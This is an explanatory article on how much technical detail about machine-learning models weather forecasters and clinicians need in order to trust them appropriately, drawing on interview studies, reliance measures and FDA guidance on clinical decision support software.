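# Explaining Machine-Learning Models to Domain Experts: How Much Technical Detail Trust Requires

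## What can be explained about a model, and what trust in it means

Weather forecasters, doctors and other professionals increasingly use predictive models that somebody else built. A predictive model is a computer program that takes facts about a case and estimates something unknown, such as the chance of large hail this afternoon or the age of a fetus in an ultrasound image. An expert user of such a model knows about the weather or the patient but need not know machine learning.

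A forecaster at a local office of the US National Weather Service might receive a new model that gives the probability of severe hail (stones at least an inch across) up to 36 hours ahead. She already has radar, satellite pictures, several simulations of the atmosphere and the national Storm Prediction Center's hail outlook, and she has little time to read on a stormy day. She has to decide whether to use the new model alongside these, and on which days it should change her forecast. In 2021 and 2022, Cains, Wirz and colleagues showed 16 forecasters either this kind of hail model or a model that predicts the type of storm, and most of the forecasters wanted at least some account of how it worked (*Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, 2024).

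### How the models work

*A Machine Learning Tutorial for Operational Meteorology, Part I* (Chase, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) defines machine learning as any method that works from data instead of physics and adjusts its own settings to make some measure of error as small as possible. Each example in the data pairs inputs with the right answer. For a model that predicts tomorrow's high temperature, the input might be the high forecast by a physical simulation, and the answer would be the high that a thermometer later recorded. Training is the search for the settings that bring the model's answers closest to the recorded ones.

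A model with thousands or millions of settings can memorise its training examples, so developers hold some data back and score the finished model on that. They need to split weather data carefully, because two pictures of the same storm taken five minutes apart are nearly identical. A random split would put near-copies of the training data into the test and make the score misleadingly high.

The hail model is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a flow chart whose questions are learned from the data. Chase and colleagues use the example of telling rain from snow. The computer tries different thresholds of surface temperature on past observations and keeps the one that produces the two least mixed groups. A common measure of mixing, the Gini impurity, adds up p(1 − p) over the classes, where p is the share of each class in the group. A group that is half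 rain and half snow scores 0.5, one that is nine-tenths snow scores 0.18, and one that is all snow scores 0. The best threshold will be near freezing. Another question, perhaps about humidity, can then split each group again.

A tree with many questions fits its training data very well but predicts new data badly. A random forest avoids this by growing hundreds of trees, each from a different random sample of the data and a random choice of inputs, and taking the average or majority of their answers. Burke, Snook and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Machine Learning–Based Probabilistic Hail Predictions for Operational Forecasting*, describe a version of the hail model with 500 trees in each forest. One forest estimates whether a simulated storm will produce hail, and another estimates the spread of hail sizes. Burke and colleagues call random forests easy to interpret, but this seems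 overstated, because a forecaster cannot trace a prediction through 500 trees as anyone could through one.

The storm-type model uses a convolutional neural network, a technique that works on images. Chase, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *A Machine Learning Tutorial for Operational Meteorology, Part II*, explain it with a radar picture of a storm that has a hook-shaped echo. The task is to predict whether a tornado will form within the hour. The program slides a small window, say three pixels by three, across the whole picture. At each position it multiplies the nine pixel values by nine weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is a new image that highlights one kind of pattern. A pooling step then shrinks this image, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. Several rounds of this, with many windows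 in parallel, reduce the picture to a list of numbers, and a last set of weighted sums turns the list into a probability.

Training adjusts the network's weights until the errors shrink, and in this example the large values end up around the hook, although nobody programmed it to look for hooks. Training can also lead a network to rely on the wrong feature. Chase and colleagues recall an image classifier that recognised horses largely by a copyright mark on the horse pictures. Such a classifier can score well as long as the mark and the horses appear together.

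Both families of technique are in current use, sometimes for the same job. *Developing Machine Learning-Based Watch-to-Warning Severe Weather Guidance* (Flora, Varga and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that predict severe weather two to six hours ahead. One used gradient-boosted trees, a method related to random forests, but with each new tree correcting the errors of earlier ones. The other was a U-Net, a convolutional network that outputs a whole map. Both beat a carefully tuned conventional method. The trees scored best, but their probabilities never exceeded 60%, while the U-Net's went as high as 100%. This limit matters to a forecaster because a 55% probability from the trees is close to the highest they ever give. She could learn this without learning what a gradient-boosted tree is.

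### What the forecaster could learn about the hail model

For their interviews, Cains and colleagues listed 20 things a forecaster might want to know about a new model or do with it. Some concern using the product on a screen, and one is the name of the developers. Most of the rest fall under six headings, which Burke and colleagues' model can illustrate.

| Kind of information | Example from the hail model |
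|---|---|
| Technique | Random forests of 500 trees, followed by a step that corrects the probabilities against past hail reports |
| Inputs | 29 variables from a set of eight weather simulations, among them updraft speed, humidity, and wind and temperature at several heights |
| Training data | Simulated storms from April to July 2017, matched with hail sizes estimated from radar |
| Test results | On 37 test days between May and August 2018, severe hail occurred about as often as the corrected probabilities implied, up to 45% |
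| Known failures | Without the correction, the model overstates the chance of severe hail |
| Reason for one prediction | Which inputs pushed up this afternoon's probability over eastern Colorado |

Model-level descriptions cover a model's technique, inputs, training data, test results and known failures. They stay the same from day to day, so a forecaster can study them in a quiet season. A case-level explanation gives the reason for one prediction. It changes with every map, and she has to read it while the storm is growing.

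Case-level explanations come in several forms. A feature attribution gives each input a share of the prediction, and SHAP is the most common method. A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most affected the result. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, combined heatmaps with comparisons. Their model estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head, and the explanation showed clinicians which parts of earlier scans the new scan resembled.

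Model-level and case-level explanations address different doubts. A forecaster who knows that the hail model's training data run from April to July has reason to be careful with every January map. Flora and colleagues give this warning about their own models, since all their cases come from the warm season. Knowing about a past failure can be just as useful. On 29 July 2018 the uncorrected hail model put the chance of severe hail in eastern Colorado above 60%, whereas an ideal outlook, drawn up afterwards from the actual hail reports using the Storm Prediction Center's method, peaked at about 38%. A forecaster who knows of this tendency can adjust for it when she reads the map. She still can't tell from either fact whether today's map is wrong for a reason specific to that case. A case-level explanation might help, for example by showing that a high probability rests on a strong simulated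 updraft when the radar shows no storm there.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers studied trust in autopilots and factory controls long before forecasters had random forests. Lee and See (2004) begin their review, *Trust in automation*, with examples of people trusting automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost their potential benefits.

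Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as a forecaster letting the hail model's output change her forecast. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. She may trust the model but have no time to open it, or distrust it but follow it because nothing else covers the hours in question.

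According to Lee and See, trust in automation has three bases: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its record and reliability. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are now using it as intended. The modeling technique, the inputs and the reasons for single predictions belong under process, while test results and known failures belong under performance. Training data could belong under either process or purpose, because they are part of how the model was made and also indicate the conditions it was meant for.

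Lee and See write that operators tend to trust automation when they can understand its algorithms and it seems able to do the job. Trust can rise even if that understanding is wrong. People who have watched a machine do well also assume that its workings are sound, and they expect good results from a machine whose workings seem sensible. Describing a model's technique therefore encourages people to infer how well it performs. That inference is weak for the hail model, because knowing that it is a random forest doesn't tell them that the uncorrected version predicts too much hail.

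Lee and See care less about how much people trust automation than about whether that trust matches what the automation can do, a match they call calibration. Trust that exceeds the system's capability leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of it leads to disuse. They also want trust to differ clearly between more and less capable automation, which they call resolution, and to follow changes in capability from moment to moment. A forecaster who trusts a model the right amount on average, but equally every day, will accept its mistakes on the days it performs badly.

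Questionnaires measure how much people say they trust a system, which is only loosely related to how much they rely on it when making decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants' statements about how far they would rely on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations. The statements accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Participants who used the underlying evidence tended to give the system lower ratings, and one remark suggests why: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A high trust score could therefore be a bad sign if the designer wants expert users to check the system's claims.

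### Measuring reliance

For numerical estimates, the usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice. The expert makes a first estimate alone, then sees the model's estimate, and then gives a final one:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a sonographer, a clinician who takes ultrasound scans, estimates a fetus's gestational age at 24 weeks. The model estimates 28 weeks, and she revises her estimate to 27. Her weight of advice is (27 − 24) ÷ (28 − 24), or 0.75, because she moved three-quarters of the way to the model's estimate. A value of 0 means that she kept her original estimate, 1 that she adopted the model's, a negative value that she moved away from it, and a value above 1 that she moved past it. The measure is unreliable when the first two estimates are very close. If the model had estimated 24.2 weeks, a shift of half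 a week toward that figure would have produced a weight of 2.5. Nicolson and colleagues therefore excluded cases where the two estimates were less than a week apart.

In their study, ten clinicians each judged 65 images alone, then with the model's estimates, and then with explanations as well. The average weight of advice was 0.65 with estimates alone and 0.71 with explanations, a difference that could easily arise by chance in so small a group. The clinicians' stated trust in the model did not change significantly either.

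A weight of 0.75 shows how far the sonographer moved towards the model's estimate, but not whether she should have. To judge that, Nicolson and colleagues compare the model's error with the error of the expert's first estimate. If the true age is 27.5 weeks, the model was off by half a week and she was off by three and a half, so moving towards the model was appropriate reliance, and staying at 24 would have been under-reliance. If the true age is 25 weeks, her first estimate was closer than the model's, so moving towards the model was over-reliance, and staying at 24 would have been appropriate.

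Oddly, this definition can count a case as over-reliance even when her estimate improves. If the true age is 25.5 weeks and she moves only from 24 to 25, her error falls from one and a half weeks to half a week. The case still counts as over-reliance because the model's estimate of 28 was further from the truth than her first estimate. Nicolson and colleagues accept this because they want to know whether following the model was justified, and a good result can also come from two errors in opposite directions.

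When the answer is yes or no, researchers often measure reliance by counting how frequently people agree with the model's advice or switch to it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that neither count shows whether the reliance was appropriate, since people can also agree with bad advice or switch to it. Agreement may not even reflect reliance, because a doctor might have made the same diagnosis without the model. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments recorded a first decision before showing the advice. Twenty of the 22 also used laypeople or online crowd workers, which seriously limits how far their results apply to forecasters or doctors.

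### The acceptance gap

People can come to trust a model more without getting better at judging its advice. In an invented example, a radiologist works with a model that marks suspicious X-rays. She accepts its advice in 70% of the cases where it is right and in 30% of the cases where it is wrong. The developers then add an explanation to every prediction. She likes the explanations, and now accepts 85% of the right advice and 45% of the wrong advice. Her trust has grown, and a questionnaire would probably detect that. But the gap between the two rates is still 40 points, so she is no better at telling right advice from wrong.

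Her results may still improve. If the model is right in 80 cases out of 100, explanations raise the number she handles correctly from 70 to 79, counting both the right advice she takes and the wrong advice she rejects. If the model is right in 50 cases, the number stays at 70, and if it is right in 30, the number falls to 64. The gain in the first case comes entirely from following a good model more often, so a plain instruction to do so would have had the same effect and taken less time to read.

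*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants received AI advice with or without explanations in ordinary language. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode 40.0% of incorrect advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The overall score for appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was laid out. The paper warns against reading this as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect. The experiment does not rule out a small improvement in that ability, but a higher overall score cannot establish one.

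The gap between how often an expert accepts right advice and how often she accepts wrong advice can also widen while her trust falls. If a list of known failures left the radiologist's acceptance of right advice at 70% and cut her acceptance of wrong advice to 15%, she would follow the model less often and make better decisions, unless the model was never wrong. A developer who looked only at trust scores might remove the list. The value of each detail an expert could learn, from the name of the technique to the heatmap on the screen, depends on whether it widens that gap.

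## What forecasters and clinicians ask to know

Developers deciding what to tell expert users can start by asking them. Forecasters and doctors know how much time they have and which doubts stop them from opening a new product. Their answers are weaker evidence about whether a detail will help them tell right advice from wrong. People sometimes ask for information that makes no difference to their decisions, and they can't ask for information they don't know exists.

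Cains and colleagues asked 16 forecasters in unusual detail what they wanted to know about a machine-learning model. They used a survey, a long interview and an exercise in which the forecasters read about a model and said how each fact affected their opinion of it.

### Sixteen forecasters and an information board

Each forecaster came from a different local office. Five were science and operations officers, who bring new research and training into an office, and the other eleven were lead or general forecasters. Their time in the Weather Service ranged from 1 to 29 years, with a median of 16. Nine examined the storm-type model and seven examined the hail model. Both products were new to all of them.

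Before the interview, the forecasters recalled a recent severe storm that had been hard to predict. With that day in mind, they rated each of the survey's 20 items as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. They did this twice, once for getting to know a new product and once for using it on shift.

The interview took about an hour and a half. In its main part, the forecaster saw one slide of basic background with example maps and rated the product's trustworthiness from 0 to 10. The forecaster then saw an information board with six virtual sticky notes, each linked to a slide on one subject, such as the technique or the test results. For each note, the forecaster read the slide, said aloud whatever came to mind, and moved the note to a panel marked "decrease", "no impact" or "increase". After the sixth note, the forecaster rated the product again.

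### What raised their ratings

Four of the notes covered the same subjects for everyone, and the other two depended on the product.

| Subject of the note | Who saw it | Raised trustworthiness | No effect | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | All | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Training data | All | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Test results | All | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Developers | All | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive maps | Storm type | 9 | 0 | 0 |
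| Use with a second weather simulation | Storm type | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Inputs | Hail | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Comparison with the official hail outlook | Hail | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Cains and colleagues report 94 placements on the board (two are missing for training data). Of these, 71 were on "increase", 20 on "no impact" and 3 on "decrease".

Of the topics that everyone saw, test results were the best received. Several forecasters said they always want them, and some named the false alarm rate or the reliability diagram, which plots forecast probabilities against how often the event happened. The two who were unmoved felt unable to interpret some of the statistics, including the Brier skill score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The skill score is the fraction by which a model improves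 on the Brier score of a reference forecast. A forecaster can understand that definition and still not know whether a skill score of 0.2 is good for a hail forecast made a day ahead.

One forecaster correctly understood from the slides that the hail model did better with low-probability events. But weather models usually do badly with those, so the forecaster suspected a misreading and wanted more information.

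The count for technique is harder to interpret, because the slide included more than the name of a method. Some forecasters liked learning what data went into the model and how the model processed it. Those who saw the hail model liked its use of an ensemble, a set of simulations run side by side. Several who saw the storm-type model were pleased that people had sorted its training images by hand. So the 13 favourable placements don't show that 13 forecasters cared whether the model was a random forest or a neural network. One of the three unmoved forecasters found the slide intriguing but said it was "just telling" about the model.

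Forecasters also drew different conclusions from the fact that people had sorted the images by hand. One assumed that the sorters were competent and counted the human labels as a strength. Another expected the sorters to have disagreed with one another, since forecasters often disagree about a storm's type. Both were applying knowledge of meteorology rather than machine learning.

Familiarity explains much of the forecasters' other reactions. They approved of training data from simulations they already used and of inputs they would have chosen themselves. Eleven thought better of a product after reading about its developers, partly because the team included people with operational forecasting experience. The other five said this didn't matter or that they took the developers' expertise for granted.

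The three unfavourable placements all concerned the data behind the storm-type model. One forecaster thought the training set was too small and too short to cover seasonal and climatic variation. Two others were uneasy that the developers had trained the network on the output of one weather simulation and then applied it to another. This information was the closest thing to a warning on the board, yet four of the nine forecasters who read it thought more highly of the product afterwards.

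### What the higher ratings are worth

The first ratings ran from 2 to 8 out of 10. Three of the seven forecasters who saw the hail model declined to give one because they felt they knew too little. After the board, all 16 forecasters gave ratings, which ran from 3.5 to 9, with the majority at 7 or above. A high rating did not mean that the forecaster was ready to use the product. One who gave an 8 at the end said they had seen only about two cases and wanted personal experience with the model before trusting it further.

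These increases do not show that the added trust was warranted, since no forecaster saw a bad model. Suppose the researchers had prepared a third board, for a hail model trained on storms from a single state and tested on those same storms. If forecasters had spotted the problem and lowered their ratings, the board would have helped them tell a good product from a poor one. But the results are equally consistent with the board merely reassuring forecasters, in which case their ratings would have climbed just as they did for the other two.

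The study also had no comparison group that rated a product twice without reading the slides. Someone who spends more than an hour discussing a product with two attentive researchers may come to like it more, whatever the slides contain. None of the six notes was devoted to known failures, the subject most likely to have lowered a rating.

The first ratings suggest another reason for caution, which is that forecasters often gave a model a middling or high rating because it agreed with their own expectations. One forecaster who had never heard of a convolutional neural network gave the storm-type model an 8 based on the opening slide, because the maps matched how the forecaster expected such storms to develop. The forecaster sensibly added that a mismatch would not have proved the model wrong. Checking a model against expectations is a reasonable way to catch gross errors, but it favours models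 that repeat what the forecaster already thinks. A model would fail this check when it is right and the forecaster is wrong, which is when it is most useful.

The group behind the interviews treats such a rating as a person's judgment of the model, not a measurement of it. McGovern's slides on the group's research, *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts*, describe trustworthiness as perceptual, meaning a person's assessment of whether something deserves trust. Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2025) add in *(Re) Conceptualizing trustworthy AI* that developers can't completely guarantee it. Under this definition, the ratings measure what the researchers intended, but the model's record determines whether a forecaster's 8 was deserved.

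### How much of the inner workings forecasters want

Earlier in the interview, the researchers had asked the forecasters how much they needed to know about how a product was derived before using it. Their answers varied considerably. One said that if a model performed well, they would "latch on to it right away" and that, because they worked in operations, they didn't need to know what was in it. Another said that knowing the strengths and limitations was critical, and knowing the derivation less so. A third thought it essential to know how a model was put together because this gave a deeper understanding of its output. A fourth wanted to know at the start what went into a model, but cared less after coming to trust it.

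Even with a trusted model, the last of these forecasters would still want to know if it was very sensitive to dewpoint, a measure of the moisture in the air. A forecaster who knows this about the model's workings can discount its prediction when the simulated air is moister than the air that weather stations are measuring. This exception narrows the disagreement, since the forecaster who cared mainly about limitations would presumably want to know this too.

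Forecasters also wanted to know which inputs a model used. One noticed that the storm-type model had put a supercell, a storm with a rotating updraft, behind the main line of storms, where they wouldn't have expected one. If they had known the inputs, they could have looked at the simulated updrafts to find out where the prediction came from. Another said that knowing which variables a product already took into account would save checking them all separately. It would also keep a forecaster from counting the same evidence twice, for instance by raising the chance of hail because of strong wind shear when the model had already done so.

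These uses require a list of inputs and some idea of how much each one matters, but not an understanding of how a random forest grows its trees. The hail slides listed the inputs without showing how much each one mattered, which was one reason two of the seven forecasters were unmoved by the note on inputs.

Some forecasters wanted more detail, as much from professional curiosity as from need. One read the scientific papers behind the tools they used, and another believed that a scientist should understand as much as possible, though "obviously not in a warning scenario".

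Forecasters and developers may also mean different things by "explainable." A developer may think of feature attributions. Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Forecaster Perceptions of Trustworthiness, Explainability, and Interpretability*, asked more than 25 forecasters what these terms meant to them. In the preliminary results, forecasters talked about their personal experience with a product, its screen layout and its place in their conversations with colleagues and emergency managers. The AI research literature defines the same terms by technical properties. Some forecasters who ask for an explainable model may therefore mean one whose forecast they can explain to somebody else.

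### Before the season and during the storm

The survey distinguishes what forecasters want to know while learning about a product from what they want to know on shift. At least half of them called 13 of the 20 items essential for one or both purposes.

| When at least half called it essential | Items |
|---|---|
| Both while learning and on shift | Known failures; test results; test results compared with those of other products; the list of inputs; seeing the inputs behind a given output; comparing predictions with observations; interacting with the product |
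| While learning only | Why the product works or fails; how it derives its output; training data; predictions for past cases |
| On shift only | Comparison with a similar product for the same time; how the prediction has changed over time |

The interviews support this division. One forecaster wanted preseason training on how the storm-type model arrived at its probabilities, not a reference for the day of a severe event. Another sometimes wished they knew more about what went into their products but found the work too fast-paced for that, especially during major storms. A third described reviewing new tools after an event to see whether they would have helped. Forecasters already have more products than they can look at, so studying one model's derivation leaves less time for other work.

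One interviewee suggested a short training module that people could return to as a refresher. A science and operations officer said the interview slides were already enough to start training staff.

Seven items, including the name of the technique and the identity of the developers, were each considered essential by fewer than half of the forecasters for both purposes. Yet 13 of these same forecasters had raised their ratings in response to the notes on the technique, and 11 in response to the notes on the developers. These results are consistent because the technique slide covered more than a name, and information can make a product seem more trustworthy even to people who don't consider it essential.

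Two of the other items that fell short concern case-level explanations or something close to them: how the model weights each input, and which information it treats as most important, with rankings and heatmaps given as examples. Forecasters placed more value on seeing the input values behind a prediction, which would let them work out the reason for themselves. But many of them had probably never used a heatmap, which would make it hard for them to call one essential.

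### Other forecasters, and more recent models

The same research group later interviewed 13 forecasters, between December 2022 and July 2023, about a neural network that predicts coastal fog. *NWS Forecaster Perceptions of New AI Guidance for Coastal Fog Prediction* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) describes a board much like the earlier one, with an added case study and analysis of the model's reasoning.

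A separate paper, *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024), combined the fog interviews with the earlier 16. Forecasters were again split over inner workings. Some cared mainly about how well a product scored and whether it helped with difficult forecasts. One fog forecaster said that good test results were useful, but that colleagues would still struggle to trust a black box without "a peek under the hood". The forecaster meant seeing the ingredients and what the model was picking up on, both of which the fog interview had shown.

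Another fog forecaster, who had used machine learning in master's research and knew more about it than most, was mainly concerned about training data. The forecaster argued that such a model could fail outside the conditions it had learned from because it isn't constrained by the laws of physics, and that a model with one example of an extreme event in a given county would predict the next one poorly. One person's case can't show how technical education affects forecasters in general, but here it led to a question about training data that a colleague without that education could also ask if someone suggested it.

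For 12 of the 29 forecasters, the researchers called the product "new guidance" and gave the same technical details, but did not mention AI until near the end. None said that learning this made them think worse of the product. A few were more enthusiastic, and one admitted that they would probably assume a machine-learning product was better than one without it, but doubted that this was the right way to think. The label itself therefore influenced some forecasters, although it is not evidence of accuracy.

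In the interviews, several forecasters also said they believed that a machine-learning model keeps learning from its mistakes after its release, but developers generally train a model once and perhaps retrain it from time to time. A forecaster with this misconception might notice that a model predicts too much hail and wait for it to correct itself. She would not ask whether it keeps learning because she thinks she already knows, so a useful description has to include some facts that nobody requested.

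Wirz and colleagues point out that their sample may lean towards people who are open to AI. Offices could decline to take part, and a forecaster who disliked the idea may not have wanted to say so to researchers in the field.

A larger survey supports the view that forecasters have no special objection to machine learning. *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology* (Harrison, McGovern and colleagues, 2025) examines the common explanation that forecasters seem reluctant to adopt machine-learning products because the methods are opaque. The team surveyed participants in the 2021 Spring Forecasting Experiment, a yearly event where forecasters and researchers try out new severe weather products. McGovern gives the number as 133, including students. The participants judged machine-learning products much as they judged other kinds of guidance.

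Wirz and colleagues note that, in earlier research on ordinary weather simulations, forecasters also cared more about skill and usefulness than about the full details of how the simulations were developed.

In the survey, operational forecasters, researchers and academics differed notably on what makes a new product succeed. A developer therefore can't safely use colleagues as stand-ins for forecasters when deciding what a description should contain. Harrison and colleagues also stress the need for thorough training and explainable product behaviour.

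In the 2024 experiment, participants assessed three AI models that forecast global weather (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet) and compared them with the GFS, a conventional American simulation, at a range of seven days. According to McGovern, knowing the developers was the least important influence on trust, both for forecasters and for researchers and model developers. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier survey, in which 11 forecasters' opinion of a product rose when they read about its makers. Those forecasters were reacting to a slide about a well-qualified team, whereas the 2024 participants said how important a factor was to them. People may be influenced by a good reputation and still rank it last, and in the earlier survey, too, fewer than half had called knowing the developers essential.

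The 2024 participants also preferred the GFS more often than it had the better objective score. McGovern suggests that they liked its realistic detail. If so, experienced people judging a forecast by eye were partly influenced by its appearance, and they may not mention such influences when they say what makes them trust a model.

Some requests have been specific to the newest models. While the European weather centre ECMWF was running its data-driven models as an experiment, national weather services told it that they wanted to understand the models better, get output for more variables and see tests on extreme weather. The request for extreme-weather tests matches the worry of the fog forecaster with the master's degree. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, has since put a suite of global AI models into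 operation. The forecasters interviewed between 2021 and 2023 were mostly judging prototypes. Those who now use such models every day may care less about how they work, if their interest fades as their trust grows, as one forecaster's did.

### What clinicians ask

Doctors' questions before adopting a model resemble the forecasters' in many ways. For *"Hello AI"* (2019), Carrie Cai and colleagues studied what medical experts want to know when they start using a diagnostic assistant. They interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for single predictions, the pathologists wanted to know the model's strengths and limitations and the goal its designers had optimised it to meet. They also asked about its point of view, such as how strict it was with borderline tissue, and compared this to knowing a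 colleague's habits before asking for a second opinion. These questions would apply to any newer model as well.

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about explaining the reasons for a single prediction. Eight of the 15 had never used AI at work. The interviews covered a prototype that warns of decompensation, a rapid worsening of heart failure. It is a random forest that estimates the risk from seven blood values. The researchers had only 173 observations from 118 patients and say the model is not fit for clinical use.

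Every participant saw the same patient's risk explained in three ways. A SHAP bar chart showed how much each blood value raised or lowered the estimate. A table of counterfactuals listed altered blood values that would have changed the prediction. An anchor, a short rule, stated conditions on two blood values that were enough to put the patient in the high-risk band.

Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first, two chose the anchor and one chose the counterfactuals. They liked SHAP's bars and colours because they could take them in quickly. Many found the anchor too simple, and one said they learned nothing new from it. The counterfactuals interested people but took longer to read, and six participants had trouble with the format, typically mistaking the alternative scenarios for measurements taken over time. Eight wanted some combination of the three.

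The ranking compares only three case-level explanations. Participants couldn't choose a page of test results or a list of known failures instead of the bar chart, so the study doesn't show which of these clinicians would prefer.

The clinicians mostly wanted medical information added to the explanations. A nurse asked for the normal range of each blood value. One cardiologist wanted to see how the values had changed over time, because a steep rise can matter more than a single reading. Another said that a risk of 83% meant little alone, but that a tenfold increase would be a reason to phone the patient at once. A third complained that the anchor's risk band, from 67% to 100%, did not help in deciding which patient to see first. Only a few asked in detail what a SHAP value was, and a brief explanation cleared up the confusion over the chart's labels. One cardiologist, though, wanted to understand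 the algorithm after seeing a patient reduced to two numbers in the anchor.

Clinicians also judged the explanations by how a colleague might act on them. In one scenario, the predicted risk was lower when haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, was higher. A cardiologist warned that this might prompt somebody to order a transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment. The prediction reflected a statistical pattern, but the table made it look like advice, and it took medical knowledge to notice the danger.

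Experts who want an explanation may not use it. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, reviewed research on experts who work with AI and found that they often reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to their task. Opinions given after a single patient case don't show whether a cardiologist will still open the bar chart after a hundred cases. Five of the participants said that trust would depend on continued use. There is also little research on this. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 studies of AI in cardiology, only 11% of which used feedback from healthcare professionals to evaluate their explanations.

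One set of answers gives a reason to be cautious about experts' satisfaction with explanations. When interviewers asked what each explanation conveyed about the reliability or accuracy of the prediction, nine participants answered favourably for SHAP and five unfavourably. But a SHAP chart contains no error rate or record of past cases, and it would divide a badly wrong estimate among the inputs in the same way. The nine may have been judging how well the chart matched their expectations, since ten participants remarked that it agreed with their clinical reasoning. One of the ten had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to matter most, and it ranked first on the chart.

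## What the law requires professionals to be told

Medical regulators have had to decide how much professionals should know about a model, whether or not they ask. Blackman and Veerapen found in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) that ethicists disagree about whether a clinical model needs to be explainable at all, but a company that sells one still has to know what to put on the label. Two sets of rules in the United States and one in the European Union partly address this, though none of them covers a hail model in a Weather Service office.

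To compare the rules, suppose a company sells hospitals a program that estimates each patient's chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within six hours. The program uses gradient-boosted trees and reads 30 values from the patient's record. The company trained it on 80,000 admissions at three city hospitals and tested it on 20,000 at a fourth, where 1,000 patients developed sepsis. The program raised an alarm for 750 of them and for 3,750 patients who never developed sepsis, so only one alarm in six was correct. Among patients taking drugs that suppress the immune system, it caught only half the cases.

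The alarm sounds for a 71-year-old man. The laboratory hasn't yet reported his lactate, a blood value that often rises in sepsis, so the model has used an average instead.

### The FDA's test: can the doctor check the reasoning?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In December 2016 Congress excluded some decision software from that category. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's current guidance, lists four criteria a program must meet to be excluded. The program must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work with ordinary medical information, like a diagnosis or a single lab result, and it must support a health professional's decision. Its purpose must also include letting the professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily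 on the software.

A company whose software meets all four criteria can sell it without device review. Disclosure here is therefore a condition of the exemption rather than a requirement for every model. Congress in effect let the doctor's own check replace the agency's. A model that analyzes X-rays can't qualify, however good its heatmaps are, because it fails the first criterion.

To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers tell the professional:

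- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients
- which inputs it needs, why they matter, how to obtain them and what quality they must have
- the general approach behind the recommendations, such as an expert panel, statistical modelling or machine learning
- what data the developers relied on, in enough detail for her to judge whether those patients resemble hers and whether the developers kept development and validation data apart
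- how the software did in clinical studies, including any groups in which its performance was untested or highly variable
- with each recommendation, relevant facts about the patient and any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs

Only the third item concerns technique, and a few plain sentences could cover it. The FDA wants this information even when the algorithm is complex or a trade secret. But the guidance isn't binding, and a company may satisfy the law another way.

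Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the agency's text, includes an FDA example of what the agency considers too little information. A program reads a patient's record and latest mammogram report, then lists options for follow-up. The label gives the program's purpose, users and patients, and doctors know that the algorithm learned from 100,000 cases at 10 clinical sites. The FDA still classes the program as a device. Doctors can't tell which facts it takes from the record, whether the development and validation data were independent, or how the cases were distributed across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups. They also can't see which variables most influenced a recommendation, and knowing the type of algorithm would not tell them any of this.

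### What changed from the 2022 version

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new text with a minor correction on 29 January. Its requests about data and validation match the 2022 version, transcribed in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, almost word for word. Its request about technique is weaker. In 2022 the agency asked for a summary of "the logic or methods relied upon". It now asks for a summary of the "general approach", at a level of detail that suits the user and the setting, and mentions logic and methods only as optional contents.

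The agency also warned against information overload. Developers should put the facts that matter most to the decision first and make further detail available as appropriate. The forecasters in Cains and colleagues' study similarly distinguished what they needed on shift from what they could study beforehand.

For predictive models, a change in how the FDA treats single answers probably matters more. Under the 2022 guidance, a risk score for a specific disease counted as a specific diagnostic or treatment output, which made the software a device no matter how well the company explained it. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is a program that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised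 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that the agency didn't say how developers should judge what is "clinically appropriate". The FDA also removed the 2022 warning that people accept a single answer more readily than a list of options, but gave no new evidence against it.

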